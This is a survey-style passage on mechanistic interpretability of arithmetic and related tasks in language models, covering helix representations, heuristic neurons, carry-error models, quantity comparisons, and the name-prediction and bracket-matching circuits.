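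The waves also help explain when a model learns to add well. Before its extra training, GPT-2-XL already represented numbers using waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, presumably because they are useful for ordinary text. A copy trained from random weights developed no such waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smallest GPT-2 model reached 54% from a random start. When Zhou and colleagues gave it pretrained number representations and left the rest random, it reached 100%.

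### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without additional training, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that the models represent a number *a* as

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The list in brackets has nine entries, one for the number's size and two for its position on each of four circles. The matrix C, fitted separately for each layer, maps these nine values into the model's activations. With a single circle, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, like steps on a spiral staircase.

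To test whether the model uses the helix, they patched activations from one sum into another and measured how much this raised the logit of the first sum's answer. Patching in a number's real activation raised it by up to 8.34, and patching in the activation calculated from the helix formula raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose compression to nine dimensions. The formula also worked for numbers they hadn't used to fit it. It did worse than the general-purpose compression on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the helix doesn't capture everything these models represent about numbers.

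For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Kantamneni and Tegmark also describe what happens to the helices:

1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own positions.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for *a* + *b*.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into logits.

They think the third step adds angles, like the Clock from modular addition. On the circle with period 10, a number ending in 6 is at 216° and a number ending in 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is 180° after subtracting a full turn, the position of numbers ending in 5.

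The evidence for this step is indirect. The formula for helix(a + b) fits the activations at the last position well, and in some layers it fits them better than a 27-dimensional compression does. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation that multiplies the coordinates, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They suspect that Llama's more complicated type of neuron allows other methods.

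The description also gets much longer when it includes neurons. GPT-J gets 80% of the prompts right when all but about 4,600 of its neurons are set to their average values. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the input of each of these 4,600 neurons with a sum of straight lines and waves, which takes 27 numbers per neuron, or about 124,000 altogether. These fits gave about 75% of the performance of the real values. Still, this description is more regular than the catalogue of heuristics, because all the neurons follow one template with the same four periods.

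The circles may be useful because they tolerate imprecision. In GPT-J's early activations, the numbers from 0 to 99 lie almost exactly on a straight line. But when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers using only their positions on that line, they got less than 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

### Why the errors are often 10

GPT-J gets 19.5% of the sums in this study wrong, and more than half of its wrong answers are numbers. Of these numeric answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high.

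The four circles help explain this. Suppose each contributes a wave of equal strength that peaks at the right answer, which then scores 4. A number 10 away scores 3.81, because the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 also peak there and the wave with period 100 is only slightly below its peak. A number 1 away scores only 1.12. The highest-scoring wrong answers are therefore 10 above and 10 below the right one, and a little noise can raise one of them above it.

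Kantamneni and Tegmark rejected a failure to carry as the explanation for answers that are 10 too low, because these mistakes were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. They found instead that the strongest period in the final logits is usually 10. The logits also tend to slope downwards as numbers get larger, which favours answers that are too low over answers that are too high. The four waves alone would not have predicted this asymmetry.

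Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. When GPT-J was given four worked examples, 93% of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, as were all the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A description in terms of waves therefore predicts the size of a typical mistake much better than the catalogue of heuristics does. It doesn't predict which sums a model will get wrong, although GPT-J does worse with larger numbers.

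### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They used an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on a single prompt. The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for roughly 36 and roughly 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare the features in the middle of each path to entries in a lookup table. Combining the paths gives the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, which is 95. The answer is correct as long as the estimate is within 5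 of the true sum. An estimate just below 90 would give 85, which is off by 10.

The model uses a lookup step because a neuron that adds one contribution from each number, and is active if the total is positive, cannot detect every sum ending in 5 and nothing else. If it is active for 6 + 9 and for 8 + 7, the four contributions together are positive. The same four contributions make up 6 + 7 and 8 + 9, so it must also be active for at least one of these, although neither sum ends in 5. Using one neuron per pair of digits avoids the problem, and the next layer can combine their outputs.

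When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This description is short, but it doesn't match the graph. According to Lindsey and colleagues, this is because a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic through a separate process.

Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 + 9 active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a table of costs, a list of astronomical measurements, and a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. At one volume a year from the journal's founding in 1960, volume 36 falls in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998, as the feature's label would suggest. They don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for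 addition, so the label can't predict all the places where the feature will be active.

### One mechanism or several

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on arithmetic in language models into algorithmic accounts, including Kantamneni and Tegmark's, and heuristic accounts. Much of the apparent conflict between them arises because researchers studied different models, inputs and levels of detail.

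| Account | Models | Inputs | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B, with similar results for Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J | four operations, numbers from 0 to 300 | single neurons |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-XL after extra training, with early evidence for GPT-J and Phi-2 | addition, numbers up to 260 | waves in what each layer adds to the logits |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, with less detail on Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B | mostly addition, numbers from 0 to 99 | how the model represents numbers and which layers transform them |
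| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | two-digit addition and a few other texts | features and their connections on single prompts |

All four accounts include some parts that estimate the answer's size and others that narrow down its digits. A neuron that responds to answers divisible by 5 picks out the peaks of a wave with period 5, and a neuron for answers from 150 to 180 serves the same purpose as a wave with a long period. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features are involved but regard them as only part of the mechanism. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) connects the neuron and Fourier descriptions in Llama-3.1-8B by identifying 28 neurons that write to Fourier features with particular periods. It also finds that this model uses ordinary base-10 addition for hours, days and months. To add 3 hours to 10 o'clock on a 12-hour clock, it would first compute 13 and then convert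 it to 1.

The accounts differ on whether the computation happens in a particular order. A bag of heuristics has no order, but in the helix account, GPT-J first builds a representation of the sum and then produces the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues gave GPT-J bare problems with numbers up to 300, and it got 23% of the additions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark used smaller numbers and instructed it to output only a number, and it got 80.5% right.

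The two accounts could fit together if many of the heuristic neurons belong to the last step. A neuron that responds to answers from 150 to 180 needs information about the answer. The catalogue lists this condition but not how the neuron detects it, and a helix for the sum could be one source of that information. Llama may also differ from GPT-J in more than minor details. The neuron for answers divisible by 8 doesn't match any of the helix's four periods, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the published Llama3-8B neurons include patterns they did not see in GPT-J. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that heuristics and exact computation can exist in the same model.

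Knowing how the model combines the two numbers would settle the question, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step in GPT-J. The lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are the most concrete proposal for how it works, but they come from a different model.

### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

The citation example suggests that one set of components handles addition in very different texts. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this on three Llama models with one to eight billion weights. They posed the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the late-layer neurons separately for each format.

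The three lists overlapped most, in proportion to their length, when they contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. The researchers then kept only the shared neurons in the later layers and set the others to their averages. For addition and subtraction, this preserved nearly all the model's performance once the lists were long enough. Removing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed that performance. Both tests left the attention heads and the earlier layers untouched, so the result applies only to the final part of the computation.

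They also sorted the shared neurons with the method of Nikankin and colleagues. In the largest model, 594 of the 784 neurons shared for addition fitted at least one family of heuristics. Only 53.9% of these fitted exactly the same families in all three formats, compared with 23.5% for subtraction. Both percentages are far above chance (about 5% and 1%), and the sets of families usually overlapped. But a neuron's entry in the catalogue can need changing when the same problem is written in words.

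Format can greatly affect accuracy. The largest model gets 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. To find out why, Naganna and colleagues collected problems that the model solves in one format and fails in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With the neurons shared by the top-50 lists, this fixed more than 97% of failed symbolic additions and subtractions, whether the successful run used code or words. For multiplication, it fixed 80% to 85%. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons fixed almost none of the failures.

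Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same circuit in every format and that the failures come from how active its neurons are. The repairs support this, but they are less surprising than the percentages make them seem. The successful run contained the same two numbers, so its activations probably already carried the right answer. The experiment shows that the rest of the model can use those activations in either format. It doesn't explain why the neurons had the wrong activations in the failed run, and the catalogue of heuristics would need to include that explanation before it could predict a mistake.

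## Long additions and comparisons of quantities: short rules that predict errors

The catalogue of heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B has thousands of entries but is little help in predicting which problems the model will get wrong. Other researchers have started from the mistakes and looked for a short rule that fits them. Such a rule leaves out most of the mechanism, but anyone can apply it to a new problem without running the model.

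### Why carries are hard to know in advance

On paper, people add from right to left, so they know each carry by the time they need it, but a language model writes the leftmost digit first. In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12 and send a carry to the tens. That carry raises the tens from 9 to 10, which sends another carry to the hundreds. The model has to account for both carries before it can write the 4 in 402.

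*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that writing the lowest digit first would make this easier. If two digits add up to 9 and the answer shows a 0 below them, a carry came in and the model has to pass it on. If the answer shows a 9, no carry came in. The model only has to check the neighbouring column.

### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models estimate each carry from the next column alone. If the digits in that column add up to *t*, the rule considers two possible carries:

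⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + c_max)/10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and c_max is the largest carry that could arrive from further right (1 when adding two numbers, 3 when adding four). If the two results agree, the rule uses that carry. If they differ, it picks one at random.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13. This produces a carry of 1 whether or not the units add another 1, so the rule correctly gives 4 as the first digit. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9. This produces a carry only if the units add another 1, so the rule gives 3 or 4 at random.

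For two numbers, the rule can't resolve only one of the 19 possible digit sums, which is 9. Baeumel and colleagues therefore predict that the first digit will be right 97.4% of the time, falling to 87.8% for four numbers and about 55% for ten. These figures treat all digit sums as equally likely, but 9 is the most common sum of two random digits and comes up 10% of the time. Using the actual frequencies, the prediction should be 95% for two numbers and 85% for four.

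The team tested models on sums of three-digit numbers, with 5,000 problems for each number of operands. With two operands and no worked example, Gemma-2-2B got 92.2% of first digits right, Mistral-7B 94.0% and Gemma-2-9B 98.8%. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy is too high for a model that strictly follows the rule. With more operands, accuracy fell roughly as predicted, but it was lower than predicted with eight or more.

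A more specific test used sets of 100 two-number problems with different patterns of carries. This is how often the models got the hundreds digit right:

| Tens digits | Carry from the units | Rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 9 | no | settles it | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| below 9 | yes | settles it | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| above 9 | no | settles it | 100% | 99% | 100% |
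| exactly 9 | yes | must guess | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| exactly 9 | no | must guess | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The rule is very good at locating the errors, but it overestimates how often they happen. Guessing would give 50% in the last two rows. A tendency to guess "carry" can't explain the higher scores, because it would raise one row and lower the other by the same amount, so all three models must have some information about the units.

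The internal evidence is consistent with this weaker version of the rule. Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' activations just before the hundreds digit. The probes predicted the tens digit of the answer much better than the units digit, for which accuracy stayed below 24%. They conclude that the models do not use the units. But the activations could encode whether the units produce a carry without encoding the units digit of the answer, and the probes tested only for the digit.

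They also patched neurons in Gemma-2-9B that earlier work had linked to the tens digit. While the model was solving 347 + 231, they replaced these neurons' values with those from 347 + 482, where the tens digits produce a carry. The probability of starting the answer with 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of starting it with 6 rose by 48.8. So the neighbouring column supplies a carry, although this doesn't rule out a contribution from columns further right.

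Llama-3 writes three digits at a time, so the test used six-digit numbers, where the last digit of the first group depends on carries from the second group. The 70-billion-parameter version got this digit right 79% of the time without carries, 67% with a carry from the next column, and 48% when the carry started one column further away.

### Close carries in very long sums

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models, mostly from 2025 and including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. They define a *close carry* as a column whose total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. A model makes a close-carry error if it carries a 1 when the total is 9, or fails to carry when the total is 10. In 11 + 19, for example, the units total 10, so an answer in the twenties would be a close-carry error. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction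 In Language Models* (2025) defines carry errors in the same way, after an inspection of small models' written-out multiplications.

The other common error is misalignment, where a model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. Together, the two types match 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 55.6% by Gemma 3 27B. Most of Claude's errors are close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's are misalignments. These percentages describe errors after the fact, but misalignment also comes with one prediction. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, and it is more accurate when the length is a multiple of three, which leaves no digits over.

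Close carries include every column that the lookahead rule can't settle, along with some that it can:

| Digits | Incoming carry | Total | Lookahead rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 9 | must guess |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 10 | must guess |
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 9 | settles it: no carry |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 10 | settles it: carry |

In random sums, almost half of close carries are like the last two rows. If models fail on these too, looking only one digit ahead can't be the only cause of the errors. Bie and colleagues sort errors by the column's total, which doesn't separate these cases from other close carries.

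They also propose a model of these errors with a single parameter. Suppose that a language model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. The probability of getting a sum with *n* close carries right is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of all columns are close carries, so a sum with 15 of them typically has about 75 digits. If *p* is 0.05, the probability of a correct answer is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

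To test this, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and left out answers with other kinds of error. They chose *p* for each model to match its error rate on these sums, so only the position of the first error served as a test. With *p* = 0.05, that error should fall at the first close carry in 5% of sums and at the fifteenth in 2.4%. Gemma 3 27B fitted this pattern best. Several other models made fewer errors than expected at the last close carry, which fits their generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits.

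A good fit doesn't prove that the errors are independent, as *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) cautions about a similar formula for counting errors. The formula here also treats all close carries as equally likely to go wrong, so it can't predict which of the 15 will.

### Carries as a continuous quantity

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, have a proposal for why some carries are riskier than others. They studied how Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, adds three ten-digit numbers. For each digit of the answer, they define a *carry potential*:

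Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, Φ is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, just above the threshold for a carry of 1. For 147 + 293, Φ is 1.40.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model estimates Φ with random noise and then rounds down. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, errors should be common when Φ is near a whole number and rare when it is about halfway between two. The error rates followed this pattern, and a curve with σ = 0.05 explained 80% of their variation. Of the wrong digits the team examined at one position, 93% were off by one. At this noise level, a model would miss the carry in 147 + 255 about 34% of the time and almost never make a mistake on 147 + 293.

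The same noise level would also explain why the models that Baeumel and colleagues tested did better than guessing. When the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits are random, this noise level implies 68% accuracy with a carry from the units and 76% without one. Mistral scored 77% and 71% in these two cases, and Gemma-2-2B scored 68% and 75%. The agreement may be partly luck, because σ comes from a different model and much longer sums. In Qwen3-4B, σ also rose to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five, so it has to be measured again for each kind of problem.

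Probes on the model's last layer identified the true incoming carry 96.8% of the time and the last digit of the column's own sum 98.6% of the time, on sets balanced between the possible values. Wen and colleagues then tried to recover the correct answers from the probe readings. They got 96.0% of digits right when they combined the probe's column sum with the true carry, but 90.5% when they combined the true column sum with the probe's carry. The carry therefore seems to be the weaker part of the calculation.

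Wen and colleagues could also change the output digit by pushing activations from one carry towards another, and cases near a threshold needed a smaller push. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the push was in the last layer, between groups of activations that lead to different digits, and may have changed the digit directly rather than through the carry.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, applied a stricter test to Olmo-3-7B, which wrote out its reasoning before answering. An intervention had to reverse one carry and change only the digit that depends on it. One method succeeded in 12.5% of 64 test pairs for the final version of the model and 1.6% for an earlier version, and activation patching never did. Probes could read the carries in this model too, and Dalton notes that the model may still use them, since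 the interventions may have targeted the wrong places.

### Comparing quantities with units

Similar rules can describe a task without carries. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* tested seven open models on questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" An exact method would convert both lengths to the same unit. A model could instead combine two cues: 110 is larger than 1.2, but a metre is larger than a centimetre.

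The models made most of their mistakes when the two quantities were close. Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, got every comparison right when the quantities differed by a factor of 10 to 100, but only 75% to 79% when they differed by a factor of less than about 1.6. If the units differ in such a close comparison, the cues always conflict, because the quantity with the larger unit has the smaller number.

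The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other, then fitted simple formulas based on different candidate cues. For metric lengths, these are the shares of the variation that the formulas explained on new comparisons:

| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| which number is larger, which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |
| the same, with coarse steps for how much larger | 84% | 75% |
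| all the candidate heuristics together | 89% | 69% |
| both quantities on a common scale | 69% | 4% |
| the exact ratio of the quantities | 69% | 2% |

Simpler cues, such as the first digit or the number of digits, explained at most 19% for close comparisons. So two yes-or-no questions predict most of the model's preferences, including many of its mistakes.

But they can't explain all of its correct answers. The cues are the same when comparing 4.6 cm with 46.4 mm as when comparing 4.7 cm with 46.4 mm, but the correct answer changes, so a model that used only these cues would get one of the two wrong.

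To test the cues inside the model, the researchers looked for parts of its activations that correspond to the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, both on a logarithmic scale. They replaced these parts with values from other questions and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. It did in 89% of cases, compared with 81% for a version based on the two quantities on a common scale, 78% for one that treated both numbers and both units separately, and 50% expected by chance.

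This supports the idea that the model handles numbers and units separately, but it doesn't show that the model uses heuristics. The researchers predicted the effect of each replacement by adding the two logarithmic differences, which gives the exact answer. They warn that exact and heuristic computation may coexist in one model, and claim only that the heuristics explain the model's behaviour better than the alternatives they tried.

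### New models and new prompts

A rule fitted to a model's behaviour doesn't show which changes to the model or the prompt would make the rule fail. The pattern for quantities was fairly robust. Accuracy fell for close comparisons in all seven models, with several wordings and both short and long unit names. Qwen3-4B-Base chose the same quantity 94% of the time when the two were swapped. But a related model that reasons in writing often converted the units explicitly, and the two cues wouldn't predict its answers in those cases.

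Error rates for long sums are less stable and can change with the prompt. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on the same 35-digit sums with three kinds of prompt. The model got 26% right when it answered directly, 14% when it reasoned step by step, and 39% when the prompt supplied a procedure. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro made few errors when it could run code, and that those came from not using the tool or miscopying its result.

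Newer models have also made the old error rates obsolete. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested models on 220 long sums and products, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per answer. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. A 1,000-digit sum has about 200 close carries, so a model with *p* = 0.05 would get about one in 30,000 right. GPT-6.1 Sol got at least 17 of the 20 sums of this length right, which implies a *p* of about 0.001 or less. The formula could still hold with this lower *p*, but these scores alone can't show whether the remaining errors are close carries.

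Testing more sums can't guarantee that a rule will continue to hold. Mohsenvand proves that if each step of a calculation can depend on all the earlier steps, as in written reasoning, then for any finite set of tests there is a possible system that passes them all and makes a mistake on a longer problem. Mohsenvand avoids this by training a small model that sees only three cells of a worksheet at a time. The model can encounter 2,446 different views and handles all of them correctly, so its steps are correct for sums of any length. The guarantee also depends on a conventional program that chooses which cells to show and writes down the results.

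## Name prediction and bracket matching: testing descriptions on unfamiliar inputs

The short rules for arithmetic errors summarise a model's answers, so they can't show which new inputs will make the model work differently. A description of the mechanism that produces those answers should let a reader predict which inputs will break it. Such predictions would also make the description falsifiable, and Barez and colleagues list falsifiability among the standards for interpretability in recent work.

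### The circuit that chooses "Mary"

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, and the average gap was 3.56.

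The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

To find the circuit, the team worked backwards from the output. They replaced what each head sends directly to the logits with what it would send for a sentence with three unrelated names, and looked for the heads that changed the gap most. Then they searched in the same way for the heads that influence those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads:

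| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | at the second "John", look back to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | send the same signal, using the marks left by the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for subject, here John) | 4 | at the last word, pick up this signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
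| Name mover | 3 | at the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | mostly take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

The S-inhibition heads send two signals. One identifies the name to avoid and the other identifies the place where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues altered the signals separately, by taking the heads' outputs from prompts with different names or a different order, and found that the average gap is approximately

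gap = 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 when the place signal is normal and −1 when it points to Mary's place. T is 1 for the normal name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary". The formula's average error over the six combinations was 7% of the normal gap. With only the place signal reversed, the formula gives −1.32 and the measured value was −0.99, which means the model ranked "John" above "Mary". The model therefore relies more on avoiding a place in the sentence than on avoiding a name, which the three-step algorithm leaves out.

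The circuit alone reproduces 87% of the full model's gap. This figure covers only attention heads, because the team left the MLP layers intact. Without the MLP layers after the first, the model gives the wrong name a higher probability. The circuit is also incomplete. When the team removed all three name movers, the gap shrank by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently. For the worst set, the circuit's gap and the model's differed by 3.09, almost as much as the model's normal gap.

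### What the 87% depends on

To isolate the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced each outside head's output with its average over sentences that have the same structure but three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and varied the test:

- Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The median was well over 100% when they did this only outside the word positions that the circuit specifies, although this version best matches the original claim about the circuit.
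- Using values from one other sentence instead of an average usually lowered the score.
- Ignoring the circuit's word positions, and replacing the outside components everywhere, lowered it too.
- Averaging over more sentences raised it.

The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's gap by the full model's. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so the circuit scores 100% if we average first. If we divide first, the prompts score 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gave the lower score for their circuit.

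The choice of replacement also determines what counts as a bad score. Miller and colleagues tested another published circuit, for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing the whole model's activations with averages reduced accuracy to about 33%, the same as guessing. Using activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduced it to 0%, because those activations push the model towards a wrong answer.

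They conclude that the ablation method is part of the task's definition. The averages preserve the information that a name should come next, so the name circuit only has to account for the choice between two names, not for why the model outputs a name at all.

That omission could account for most of the model's failures. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on this task is 79.7%, far below 99.3%. The accuracy is probably lower because an answer counts as correct only if the model ranks the right name above every other word, not just above the other name. The model gives the right name an average probability of just 49%, which leaves room for another word to rank higher. A circuit that explains why the model ranks "Mary" above "John" can't be used to predict when it will rank a third word above both.

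### Repeating the other name

The three-step algorithm has an obvious weak point. If both names occur twice, the second step removes both and leaves nothing to output.

Wang and colleagues tested this by putting an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% normally. When the extra sentence repeated John instead of Mary, the figure was 0.4%, so the errors weren't caused simply by adding a sentence. This is a real but modest success for the description. The team admits that somebody could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit, and the algorithm doesn't explain why the model was still right 77% of the time.

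Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran similar prompts through both the full model and the isolated circuit. One variant inserts "Mary was happy." before the last sentence, and another also adds "Mary sat on a bench." They used 200 prompts of each kind:

| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model's gap | Circuit's gap | Circuit's gap as a share of the model's |
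|---|---|---|---|
| one | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

When "Mary" occurred twice, the full model preferred the right name about 89% of the time. The circuit was almost always right, even though the algorithm attributed to it can't solve these prompts. Predictions based on the algorithm would therefore have underestimated the model's accuracy, and predictions based on running the circuit would have overestimated it.

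The circuit did so well because of how researchers isolate it. Only John's name repeats in the original prompts, so the circuit includes the path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but no such path from a second "Mary". The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, including the path from the second "Mary". The circuit therefore doesn't detect that "Mary" also occurs twice, so it suppresses "John" as usual and outputs "Mary".

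Nainani and colleagues traced this effect, which they call S2 Hacking, through individual heads. One S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. Two other S-inhibition heads attend much more to "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model still usually answers correctly.

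The team then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. They found the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus ten new connections for each extra "Mary". These circuits reproduce just under 80% of the model's gap. The heads detect repetition of either name, and the two signals compete.

It is less clear what decides the competition. The model does better when Mary's name comes first in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues point to a previous token head that attends mainly to whichever name comes first. But previous token heads help detect repetition, so extra attention to "Mary" should help suppress the right answer, and this head can't be the whole explanation. Nainani and colleagues leave a more detailed study of the competition to future work.

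The inventory of heads transferred very well to the new prompts, but the three-step algorithm didn't. The original prompts couldn't have distinguished "remove every repeated name" from "let the repeated names compete", because both give the same answer when only one name repeats.

### Brackets that fit two rules

With GPT-2, the unfamiliar prompts differ from those on which researchers tested the description, but the model may have seen similar sentences in training. In a study of brackets, the researchers controlled the training data as well. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to answer yes or no to sequences of up to 40 round brackets. (The lead author is not the Li of the Othello-GPT study.)

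Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule answers yes if the sequence has equally many opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket. Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could learn either one. The unfamiliar sequences had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but improper nesting, so the counting rule answers yes to all of them and the nesting rule answers no.

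| Sequence | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First bracket opens? | Kind of sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | yes | familiar |
| `(()` | no | no | yes | familiar |
| `())(` | yes | no | yes | unfamiliar |
| `)()(` | yes | no | no | unfamiliar |

The networks had one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. For each combination, Li and colleagues trained 15 networks that differed in their random starting weights or the order of the training data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new sequences of the kind they were trained on.

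The networks behaved very differently from one another on 1,000 unfamiliar sequences. Sixty-six always followed the counting rule, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, agreed with the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, but only three networks in the whole study followed it perfectly. Many of the others fell in between. Just over half of the networks adopted one of the two rules by a looser standard, which required them to agree with the nesting rule either at most 20% or at least 80% of the time. A one-line rule therefore describes many of these networks well, but not all.

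Twelve one-layer networks followed a third rule on the unfamiliar sequences, answering yes if the first bracket is an opening one. They can't be using this rule on familiar sequences, since it would get half of the "no" cases wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. All 12 networks had trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts a network doesn't need, and many other one-layer networks seemed to use the same rule for a time during training. A short description of such a network could therefore be accurate on every familiar input and still omit the rule the network follows on unfamiliar ones.

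The training settings only partly determined which rule a network learned. Two-layer networks tended to learn the nesting rule, especially with weight decay. In one- and three-layer networks, weight decay made the counting rule more likely. But changing only the random starting weights, or only the order of the data, sometimes shifted a network's agreement with the nesting rule by more than 90 percentage points.

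### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues wanted to use only a network's attention on familiar sequences to tell which rule it would follow. They defined the *depth* at each position as the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. For `())(`, the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. A sequence is properly nested if its depth ends at zero and never becomes negative, so a network that follows the nesting rule might be expected to track negative depths.

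Some heads seem to track depth. When the network is about to answer, they give every position with negative depth more attention than any position with nonnegative depth, or the reverse. The researchers called a head *hierarchical* if it did this on at least 80% of the sequences that contain both kinds of position.

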